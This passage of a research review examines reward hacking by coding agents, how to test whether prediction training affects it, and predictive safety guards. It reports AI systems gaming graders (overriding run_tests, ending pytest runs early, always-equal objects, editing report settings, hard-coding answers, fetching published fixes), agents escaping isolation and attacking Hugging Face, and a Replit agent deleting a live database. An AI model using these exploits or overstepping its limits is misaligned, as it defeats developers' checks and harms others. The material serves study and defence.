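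Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. A test of prediction training therefore needs starting data equally free of cheating examples in every group.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, the benchmark of short functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of exploits per visible pass rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 3% to 38%. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% and 14%. The models had learned to change files in the number game, but on HumanEval they mostly hard-coded the visible answers, so a test that covers only one kind of exploit could miss such a change.

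### An open environment for the experiment

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a blog post by Wong, Engels and Nanda that preceded their paper, describes a suitable setup to start from. The model writes a solution to a LeetCode problem, and the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate it. If the model defines its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the real one, but the prompt doesn't mention this. Wu and Tang used the same kind of loophole.

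The environment sorts responses by whether the solution passes the real tests and whether the model replaced the test function. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes only the model's own tests. If the solution is correct but the model also replaced the function, the response counts as an attempt at reward hacking. The evaluation varies the function's name, so a model can't succeed just by memorizing `run_tests`.

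Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. When trained with the loophole open, it found the exploit after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. It then hacked in about 79% of responses to the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it gave a correct answer but still replaced the test function. After the same training with the loophole closed, it hacked in about 0% of responses. The behaviour therefore came from reinforcement learning with an exploitable grader, which leaves a lot of room for prediction training to speed it up or slow it down.

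The post also shows why a few runs aren't enough. In one condition, the researchers penalized exploits using labels that were right 90% of the time. The hacking rate averaged 15% over three runs, but the model took up hacking in only one of them, so probably no run had a rate near 15%. In most runs across the experiments, the model either didn't take up hacking or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%.

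Testing ECHO in the published environment would require one change, because the model writes a single response and sees no terminal output that ECHO could train it to predict. Researchers could let the model run its program and read the output before submitting. They could instead leave the environment as it is and train one copy of the model on execution traces beforehand, though this would test a different kind of prediction training.

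### The missing experiment

The experiment needs at least four groups that start from the same model and use the same tasks, task rewards and number of rollouts.

| Group | Added to the task reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Nothing | Gives the ordinary rate of exploitation |
| True output | A loss for predicting the real terminal output | Tests prediction training |
| Mismatched output | The same loss, with output from another command | Keeps the practice with terminal text but breaks its link to the action |
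| Random reward | A prediction task that earns 1 or 0 by coin flip | Keeps the extra updates but gives no information about the environment |

The last two groups adapt the controls that Che and colleagues used to study task success. A token loss has no reward to randomize, so the coin flips need a separate prediction task. To match ECHO more closely, researchers could add a group that predicts random strings. Every group should also see the same kinds of terminal output while acting. Allchin's comparison similarly gave the networks without the prediction loss the same observations, seeds and training budget.

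These controls matter because any change to the updates may affect reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs with 33 recipes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were exploits. That step varied with the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach it sooner, so an equal rate of cheating at the start doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A prediction loss might act partly like a change in the learning rate, and the mismatched group would help reveal that.

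Training runs with an exploitable grader would show whether prediction training changes how soon an exploit appears and spreads during reinforcement learning. A second set of runs, with a protected grader, would show what the model does before it has been rewarded for cheating, because it would first encounter the exploit in the final test. Qwen3-4B almost never cheats under those conditions, so the second set could show an increase in cheating but hardly a reduction. A model that initially cheats at a moderate rate would suit that test better.

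Each trained model should then attempt four kinds of task:

- **Solvable tasks with the loophole open** measure how often it cheats when honest work can succeed.
- **The same tasks with the loophole closed** measure its honest ability.
- **Impossible tasks**, with one expected answer changed, measure what it does when honest work can't pass.
- **Tasks with an instruction to find an exploit** measure its ability to cheat, separately from its tendency to do so.

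In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models fine-tuned on some exploits became significantly better at using unfamiliar ones, but only when the prompt explicitly asked them to. This result supports including tests with that instruction, since tests without it would have missed the new ability. Researchers should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to look for exploits may still know how to find them.

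Researchers should also compare models that are equally good at solving problems honestly, to separate the tendency to exploit loopholes from the ability to solve problems. They can save each model at regular intervals during training and choose versions that solve the same share of problems when the loophole is closed. They should use one set of problems to choose the versions and another to measure exploitation, because a version that matches partly by luck is likely to score differently on new problems.

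Models matched on honest score may have had different amounts of training on the flawed reward, so they also need to be compared after equal numbers of updates. The matched versions should come from before hacking takes over. Honest ability can fall after that point, so a model that hacks heavily could have the same honest score as one that has barely begun to learn.

### How many rollouts and runs?

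Suppose exploitation falls from 10% to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent rollouts in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 430,$$

where $p_1$ is 0.10 and $p_2$ is 0.05. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than independent ones. With 16 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about four times as many rollouts, or 1,720 attempts spread over 108 tasks.

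These numbers are enough to compare two particular trained models. To draw a conclusion about the training method, researchers must repeat the training, because all rollouts from one model share whatever it happened to learn in that run. Even the difference Wong and colleagues found, with hacking in ten of ten runs versus six of ten, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. By the formula above, distinguishing hacking in 80% of runs from hacking in 40% would take about 20 runs per group.

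When hacking takes over is more informative than whether it ever does. Wong and colleagues found a statistically significant delay of 70 steps (p < 0.001) with the same ten runs per group. But the timing also varies between runs. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median for five others with the same recipe, their estimates were off by about 24% on average.

Such an experiment is affordable with a small model. In *Steering RL Training*, a run of 200 steps took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, and the more expensive runs cost around $60. At that price, 80 runs, 20 for each group, would cost $4,800. The original project's funding page on Manifund, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, lists total computing costs of $7,909, and an outside user comments there that the code replicates. The real cost would be higher because letting the model run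 its programs would make each rollout longer. Training for more steps would also add to the cost.

### What the results would mean

The table describes the group trained on true output, compared with the reward-only group.

| Interpretation | Exploit attempts on solvable tasks, at equal honest success | Exploit attempts on impossible tasks | Success when told to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction in tendency | Fewer | Fewer | No lower |
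| Ability effect only | No change | No change | No change or higher |
| Greater tendency to cheat | More | More | Any |
| More effective cheating | No change | No change, but more of them pass | Higher |

If prediction training reduces cheating only by making the model better at solving tasks, the prediction-trained model might still cheat less than a model without that training after the same number of updates, but the difference would disappear when the two are compared at the same rate of honest success. The reduction could be useful to a developer whose tasks are mostly solvable, though it might not last if the developer moved to harder tasks.

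More effective cheating would also be harmful, even if the model didn't try to cheat more often, because more exploits would earn rewards and training would reinforce them. If attempts fell but the model also became worse at exploiting on request, it might be trying less only because it could no longer find ways to cheat. The model would be safer for the moment, but the drop in attempts wouldn't show that it had become less willing to cheat.

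A drop in exploitation would be evidence that accurate prediction helped only if it were larger than the drop in the mismatched and random groups. If exploitation fell equally in all three groups, the extra training would be the more likely cause. The drop should also appear with more than one kind of exploit, and the program that checks for known exploits should confirm it. If only a language-model judge found fewer exploits, the agent might have learned to make them less obvious.

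Finding no difference would also leave some uncertainty. If each group cheated in 5% of 430 independent rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus three percentage points.

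## Does understanding the test harness help an agent cheat?

A test harness is a program, so an agent that is good at predicting what programs do might also predict how the harness will score its work. In the leap-year task, a test runner loads any test files and settings it finds. It imports the agent's version of `is_leap`, calls it on 2023, 2024 and 1900, and compares each result with the expected answer. It then prints a report and returns an exit code, and the grader's script turns these into a reward of 1 or 0.

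An agent that understands the test harness knows which tests run, which files affect them and what counts as a pass. Programmers need the same knowledge to debug code.

| What the agent knows | Honest use | Dishonest use |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests run | Running the right ones before submitting | Fitting the program to those tests only |
| Which files the runner loads | Finding out why a test is being skipped | Changing a file that affects the result |
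| How the runner compares answers | Finding out why a correct-looking answer fails | Returning something that passes the comparison without being correct |
| How the harness records a pass | Noticing that a run stopped before the checks | Making a failed run look successful |

Understanding the test harness has honest uses that matter a great deal on long tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler. They analysed 526 failed attempts and found signs in all but two that the agent had checked its work poorly. They think that better local tests, or a more faithful copy of the official grader, could have revealed the faults before the agent submitted. Keeping agents ignorant of how testing works would therefore make them worse at programming.

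### Models that learned about the weaknesses first

The most direct evidence that knowing the test harness also helps agents cheat comes from experiments that deliberately give models this knowledge. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues write in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) that the Anthropic study showed reinforcement learning can lead a model to reward hack using what it already knows about its testing environment.

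Hu and colleagues at Meta reused its design, training four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The grader ran the model's code with pytest, a common Python test runner, which also loaded any other files the model submitted. This left three known weaknesses. A submission could end the test run early so that it looked successful, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or include a settings file that changes how pytest reports failures.

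The models learned about these weaknesses either from the prompt or from synthetic documents about the testing environment, which they trained on before reinforcement learning. For the models trained on documents, the later prompts never mentioned reward hacking. The documents also described such shortcuts as misaligned behaviour.

To count exploits, Hu and colleagues used a second grader that called the submitted function directly and compared its answers as text, which removed all three weaknesses. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the first grader and failed the second. A manual check of 400 such cases found no mistakes.

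All four models learned to cheat in both settings. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the pass rate on the first grader rose while the pass rate on the second stayed near zero. Telling the models not to cheat delayed the cheating and modestly reduced it. After seeing the documents, two models cheated mostly by ending the run early, and one mostly by changing the reporting. The smallest Qwen model started cheating later and cheated less often.

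Knowledge of the harness was probably not the only cause. The problems were so hard that honest work earned very little reward, and the earlier experiments by Wu and Tang suggest that this alone encourages cheating. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that the documents mattered. They showed other agents code written by the trained models and measured how often those agents copied an exploit. Exploits spread widely from models that had both read the documents and trained with reinforcement learning, but hardly at all from models that had done only one. This suggests that both steps were necessary, although the experiment measured how far exploits spread, not how often the models cheated.

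### Knowing, being able and being willing

A model can know about a weakness without being able to use it. EleutherAI, a research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty grader, and the problem description gives enough hints to work out the fault. When asked to look for exploits, Llama models found significantly fewer than Qwen models. After fine-tuning on other exploits, Qwen3-4B still missed many kinds, and the programs it wrote without exploits often failed on unusual inputs.

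A model's ability to find ways a grader can fail doesn't determine how often it cheats, though. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of unfamiliar exploits when asked to. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS-20B cheated in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3-32B.

Hu and colleagues found even larger differences among recent commercial models. Each model received three passing programs for other problems, written by an agent that had learned to change the test report. Gemini 3.1 Pro then submitted its own exploit in 69% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability probably doesn't explain its low rate. But it went on to cheat in 14.5% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it saw the error report. The models could also infer from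 the examples that such code was acceptable, so these rates reflect imitation as well as knowledge.

*Countdown-Code* also found large differences between models after identical training. Its HumanEval results give little support to its conclusion that larger models and those specialised in coding are more vulnerable. After training, the coding model cheated barely more than the general model of the same size, and the largest of the three models had the lowest rate of cheating, 17%.

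Recognising an exploit as cheating doesn't seem to stop a model from using it either. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B about the three mechanisms before and after reinforcement learning with a prompt that condemned cheating. Both times, the model identified them as reward hacks. But when asked about its own code, it sometimes described the same mechanism as a way to prevent reward hacking, and did so more often after the training.

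### New exploits late in training

Agents can also learn about their environment during reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on GitHub bugs whose fixes were already published. The team removed each project's links to its online copy, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. Later in training, the agents found new ways to reach the fix, such as restoring the link or downloading the project again.

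Other developers saw similar behaviour. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents searched the project's history or downloaded the original source code, until the developers hid the history and blocked most network access. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that read newer versions of a project or the public discussion of its bug. To work out where the answer was likely to be, these agents needed some understanding of how the task was built, but not of how the tests run or how the harness records a pass. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether understanding the harness helps an agent cheat.

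*The Verification Horizon* counts both kinds of behaviour in rollouts from a Qwen Team model. "Evaluator-aware patching" means writing a repair with the grader in mind.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Tampering with the harness | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
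| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

The team had already removed later versions from the projects' histories and closed some other leaks. Rollouts in which the agent tried to exploit the harness passed less often than average, while those in which it retrieved a solution passed more often. The team concludes that closing the leaks made trying to exploit the harness less rewarding. That is plausible, but agents may also try this mostly on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if the exploits helped.

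The Qwen Team then trained a model with a monitor that penalised suspicious actions, mainly attempts to find the published fix. A reviewing agent regularly examined new rollouts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without the monitor passed 77.8% of the time, but more than half of those passes involved an action on the list. The model trained with the monitor passed 65.7% of the time, almost always without such an action. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise exploits and to count them, so the second model's count may be low partly because it cheats in ways the monitor misses.

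### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried hard to learn how a grader worked. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret value as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

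METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. Redwood Research (2026), which published the same report, explains that the agents hoped records of other runs would reveal how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

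The agents had worked out how to produce the secret values without breaking into the programs, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject values obtained that way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated by submitting those values. This mistake kept them from using the simple exploit and led them to attempt much more ambitious ones. Predicting the scorer better might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only by making it easier for the agents to cheat on the benchmark.

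The investigators had access to the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, though they describe that analysis as often unreliable, and the material omitted some activity. The incident is good evidence that agents without a legitimate solution may value information about a grader, but it doesn't show how much more often agents cheat when they have that information.

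### When the grader holds

Understanding a grader helps an agent cheat only if the grader has a weakness. Before releasing their benchmark, Desai and colleagues had an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work and revised any task where it succeeded. They also restricted network access in some tasks and checked for tampering during and after the runs.

Of 1,300 rollouts, 13.8% included at least one attempt at an exploit. In 132 rollouts (10.2%), the agent submitted work with a deliberate bypass, and none earned a reward. Some bypasses were sophisticated, with answers encoded to match a list of hidden tests. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its rollouts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Withholding the reward therefore doesn't stop agents from trying to exploit the grader, but in training, GRPO would have had no successful exploits to reinforce.

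The audit could find only exploits that left a trace or set off one of the checks, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. The audit would have counted any other exploit as a legitimate pass, which is why Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such weaknesses directly. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, he showed a model the tests and part of the correct repair, and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. He counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct repair when he ran both. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, so the number of weaknesses that can be exploited depends on the model as well as the tests. Some of these patches may be valid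 alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

Rajan also compared attackers with and without access to the grader. On two recent sets of terminal tasks, Sonnet 5.5 made some attempts with only the information an ordinary agent would see, and others after reading the tests. It found exploits for 3 of 129 tasks, all after reading the tests. In another experiment, on the set that covers scientific work, an agent that couldn't read the tests had up to an hour per task to work out how the grader behaved and try several kinds of attack. It found no exploits for the 61 tasks it finished.

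These results suggest that knowing the actual grader matters more than general skill at guessing how graders work, though three exploits are too few for a firm conclusion. The agent's failures also don't mean the graders had no faults. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 of the scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and ran the real graders on them. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the agent had attempted four of those tasks without finding a way to pass.

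### Predicting tests to prevent cheating

Developers who fix graders also need to know what a test will do. Rajan had a language model write tests to block exploits he found on SWE-bench Verified. Each test should pass on the correct repair and fail on the exploit. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the correct repair, so using them would have penalized agents for correct work.

A language-model judge then predicted whether each test would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the correct repair, and in 16 it passed on both the repair and the exploit. Running every new test on the correct repair first removed the tests that failed on it, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong. In the run without that check, the judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks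 as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

The judge had to predict how a test would run on two versions of a program, which is close to what prediction training teaches. Better prediction could therefore help developers find and fix weak tests, as well as help agents exploit them. Nobody appears to have tried using a model trained on execution traces as the judge. CWM missed about four in five failing tests in real repositories, which is not encouraging, and running the test is more reliable when a working container is available.

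Weak tests also affect the data that models learn from. Rajan examined 873 agent rollouts that had passed their tests, taken from a set that other developers had used to fine-tune a coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of the repairs to be wrong, and two more model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. One program checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a table. A model trained to imitate such a rollout could also learn something about the harness.

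### Does prediction training supply this knowledge?

None of these studies tested trace training. Hu and colleagues gave their models written facts about specific weaknesses, whereas Meta's traces record only the lines a program runs and its local variables. Such a trace could show that a comparison returned True for an object that counts as equal to anything, but it could not show the exit code or an edited settings file, which often determine the recorded result. So a model could learn how variables change in thousands of functions without learning which settings file a test runner loads.

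Training on terminal output comes closer to teaching an agent how the test harness works, because an ECHO agent that edits a settings file also learns to predict the changed test report. But the agent learns about the harness it can run, and the hidden grader may work differently.

Coding models may also learn about test tools from documentation in their ordinary training, as Hu and colleagues point out. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recognised all three mechanisms as reward hacks before any of the experiment's training, though it only had to choose the right description from two options, which is much easier than devising an exploit. If ordinary training already covers the common test runners, prediction training may teach a model little about those and more about unusual harnesses that it has to run to understand.

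An experiment could test this by adapting Hu and colleagues' procedure. One copy of a model would train on execution traces in place of the documents, another on terminal output, and a third on neither. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning with the weak grader, and the second grader would show which copies learned to cheat and how soon.

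## Can predicting consequences before acting prevent test tampering and destructive commands?

An agent that can predict how changing a settings file will alter a test report might use that ability to cheat, and a predictive guard could use the same kind of forecast to stop it. Several groups have measured how well guards prevent data leaks, accidental damage and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in web pages. None of the guards described here has a published result for test tampering, so we have to judge from these other cases how well they might prevent it.

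### From proposed action to decision

SafePred, the guard by Chen and colleagues, is a typical example. It checks each action as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command or an edit, which doesn't run yet.
2. A language model reads the proposal together with the task, the current state of the computer, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It writes a forecast of the action's immediate effect and of its consequences for the rest of the task.
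3. The same model compares the forecast with a list of rules and names any that the action would break. The guard turns these violations into a risk score.
4. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the guard blocks it and explains why, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else. The guard checks the new proposal in the same way, up to a fixed number of attempts.

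The table shows two invented cases at each of these steps. In one, the agent in the leap-year task tries to change a test. In the other, an agent tries to delete everything in a folder of temporary files, but the variable that should hold the folder's location is empty.

| Stage | Edit to a test file | Clean-up command |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Change the expected answer for 1900 to True | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` |
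| Correct forecast | All visible tests pass, but the function is still wrong about 1900 | The command becomes `rm -rf /*` and deletes every file the agent has permission to delete |
| Rule | Change tests only if the task requires it | Delete files only inside the project |
| Decision | Block, and advise repairing the function | Block, and advise checking the variable |

The effect of the test edit is easy to predict, so whether the guard blocks it depends mostly on the rule. If the only rule is that actions must advance the task, the guard might count three passing tests as progress. A ban on editing test files would catch the edit without any forecast, but would also block an agent whose task is to update the tests. Forecasts are more useful when the tampering is indirect. If an agent edits a settings file so that the test runner skips the failing test, a good forecast would show that the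 test disappears from the report.

The rule for the clean-up command is simple, but predicting the command's effect is difficult because its text doesn't show that the variable is empty. A guard that relies on the name `BUILD_DIR` will predict that the command empties a build folder and let it run. To predict the real effect, the guard has to find the variable's value in the session's history or get it from the terminal. The agent could also avoid the need for a guard by writing `"${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

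Similar accidents happen in real use. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to leave everything unchanged. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, recovered it. A guard could have prevented the deletion only if it had a rule about the freeze and recognised that the database was live. Replit said it would take the simpler step of separating development databases from live ones.

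### SafePred against reactive guards

Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with reactive guards, which judge an action by the current situation without forecasting its effects. The agent, GPT-4o, attempted 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. Some had malicious instructions planted in documents, and in others the model might do harm by itself. The agent also attempted web tasks from the WASP benchmark, which had planted instructions too. HarmonyGuard, the reactive guard in the table, used the same language model as SafePred. All figures are percentages of tasks.

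| Guard | OS-Harm, rules followed | OS-Harm, task completed | WASP, rules followed | WASP, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on every measure, and its lead in completed tasks was especially large on WASP. However, Chen and colleagues took the guard's rules from the papers that describe the benchmarks, so the rules were written for the risks being tested. A developer may not have rules that fit the risks so well.

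The evidence that forecasts help with delayed harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent followed the rules on 41 of these both without a guard and with HarmonyGuard, and on all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them on all 44 with only the general safety prompt, but it completed only one task with that prompt. The paper lists SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks as 35.0%, which is its rate on all 100 tasks. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guard and three with HarmonyGuard.

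SafePred was also only slightly better than HarmonyGuard at recognising unsafe actions. It classified 90.6% of individual WASP steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe ones, compared with 89.5% and 5.2% for HarmonyGuard. Its larger lead in completed tasks therefore probably comes from the advice it gives after blocking an action. When Chen and colleagues removed the advice about individual steps, the agent still followed the rules on every long-term task but completed only seven of them.

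In one example, the agent tries to fix a security flaw in a web application by typing a new line over the old one. The guard predicts that this will leave invalid code in the file, so it blocks the edit and explains which two lines to delete first. The agent then makes the repair correctly. A reactive guard might have approved the first attempt because the edit was clearly meant to fix the flaw.

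The guard nearly doubled the average tokens per task on OS-Harm, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the time. Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 examples written by larger models. With this smaller forecaster, the agent followed the rules on 94% of tasks but completed 23%, almost the same as without a guard.

### Forecasts in milliseconds

A guard that writes out its forecasts can take several seconds to check each action. To avoid this delay, *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts a compact list of numbers instead of a written description. A language model converts each observation and action into numbers, and a small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the session. Before an action runs, the network predicts what the summary will be afterwards. It then estimates the risk that this action is harmful and the risk that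 has built up over several steps.

To teach the network to warn early, Lin and colleagues gave the steps before a harmful action partial risk labels. If the harmful action comes at step $h$, the target for each of the three steps before it is

$$y_t = e^{-(h-t-1)/1.5}.$$

The step just before the harm gets a target of 1, the one before that 0.51, and the one before that 0.26. At run time, the guard combines the two estimates, giving weight to recent steps, then allows, holds or blocks the action. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using harmless sessions to limit false alarms.

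DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds per check. The table compares it with SafePred, which Lin and colleagues ran on the same four benchmarks. The number before each slash is the percentage of unsafe sessions in which the guard intervened, and the number after it is the percentage of safe sessions in which the guard raised a false alarm.

| Benchmark | Main risk | DreamGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
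| SafetyDrift | Harm that builds up over several steps | 96.3 / 3.7 | 37.0 / 44.4 |
| AgentDojo | Malicious instructions in tool results | 76.9 / 29.4 | 33.5 / 5.1 |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2 / 13.6 | 37.5 / 1.2 |
| ASSE-Security | Leaks, stolen credentials, unauthorised access | 77.2 / 9.8 | 14.7 / 30.8 |

DreamGuard's best result is on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe sessions, so the 3.7% false alarm rate would be a single false alarm. Lin and colleagues kept the same thresholds on the other benchmarks, where the false alarm rate rose to between 9.8% and 29.4%. A developer would need to recalibrate the guard on sessions from their own agent.

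SafePred did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests. The tasks were different, and Lin and colleagues were comparing SafePred with their own system, so their results may understate what it can do with suitable rules. Still, its near-perfect results on OS-Harm and WASP don't automatically carry over to other tasks.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the prediction itself helps, and found that on ASSE-Security it mainly reduced false alarms. When the guard scored the current summary instead of the predicted one, it still caught 76.1% of unsafe sessions, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

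In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, 35 of 48 unsafe cases ended safely with DreamGuard, only three more than with TS-Guard, a reactive guard. Nine ended safely with no guard. With either guard, the agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks. DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action after it intervenes, so an agent that issued a mistaken clean-up command would have to find the mistake itself.

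### A check without a forecast

A reactive guard has particular trouble when an action is harmful only because of something in the environment, as with the empty variable. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 computer tasks of this kind for *OSGuard*. They took ordinary requests that an agent could already complete and changed only the environment, leaving a safe way to complete each task. In one task, the agent has to copy a file into three folders, but one folder already contains a different file with the same name. In another, it has to save changes to a shared code repository, and the folder contains a file of secret keys.

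Without a guard, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a reactive guard based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which received the request, the current screen and the proposed action. The agent could revise a blocked action up to twice. With the guard, the agent again completed 28 tasks safely, while unsafe completions fell from 17 (37.8% of tasks) to 15 (33.3%). The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it.

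The same guard correctly classified 79.9% of a larger set of 324 individual actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, but only 50.0% of the actions from these modified tasks. Good results on obvious hazards are therefore weak evidence that a guard will correctly handle a dangerous command that looks routine.

A forecast might help with such tasks, since a guard that predicted each folder's contents after copying would have to account for the existing file. But Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan didn't test a predictive guard, and a forecast can miss the same hidden detail that a reactive check misses.

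### Giving forecasts more influence

The results so far compare whole guards, which differ in their rules, models and advice as well as in whether they forecast. Zhao and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology kept most of these the same and changed how much influence the forecast had:

- **No forecast:** the agent acts on its own judgement, within the environment's usual restrictions.
- **Optional forecast:** the agent can ask for a forecast but doesn't have to follow it.
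- **Blocking:** the guard checks actions before they run and blocks those it considers too risky. The agent then has to revise them.

Each of the four models tested made the forecasts for its own actions. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, where an agent has to respect limits on which tools, files and private information it may use. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, a simulation with hazards such as pouring water near a power strip. The table shows results on the digital tasks, with the safety score first and the task completion score second. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and allow partial credit, so a safety score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of tasks were safe.

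| Model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models. The loss in task completion ranged from none for Gemini to 8.4 points for GLM. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety rose by 5.8 points and its task completion fell by 4.7 points.

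Letting agents choose whether to consult a forecaster lowered the safety scores of two models and raised those of the others only slightly. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In several examples, an agent had already prepared an action and treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to take it. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded a violation of its access rules.

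On the household tasks, blocking was much less reliable. The share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell by 0.6 to 7.1 points for the other three models. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the share of attempted actions that failed also rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. A guard that works well for one agent or environment may therefore be useless for another.

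Blocking also increased token use. On the digital tasks, average use rose 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task, and on the household tasks it roughly tripled. Much of the increase comes from resending the history and rules to the model for every check, and a code agent with long terminal output would have the same problem.

### Risks that forecasts miss

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves on recorded sessions. Seven models predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later action, would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions, counting the proposed one, on the digital tasks and up to three on the household tasks.

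The models often had high accuracy but low risk recall, the share of risky actions that they flagged. This can happen because most actions are safe, so a model that predicts no risk is usually right. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed about the same. Showing models the full task rules often improved recall but did not always improve accuracy.

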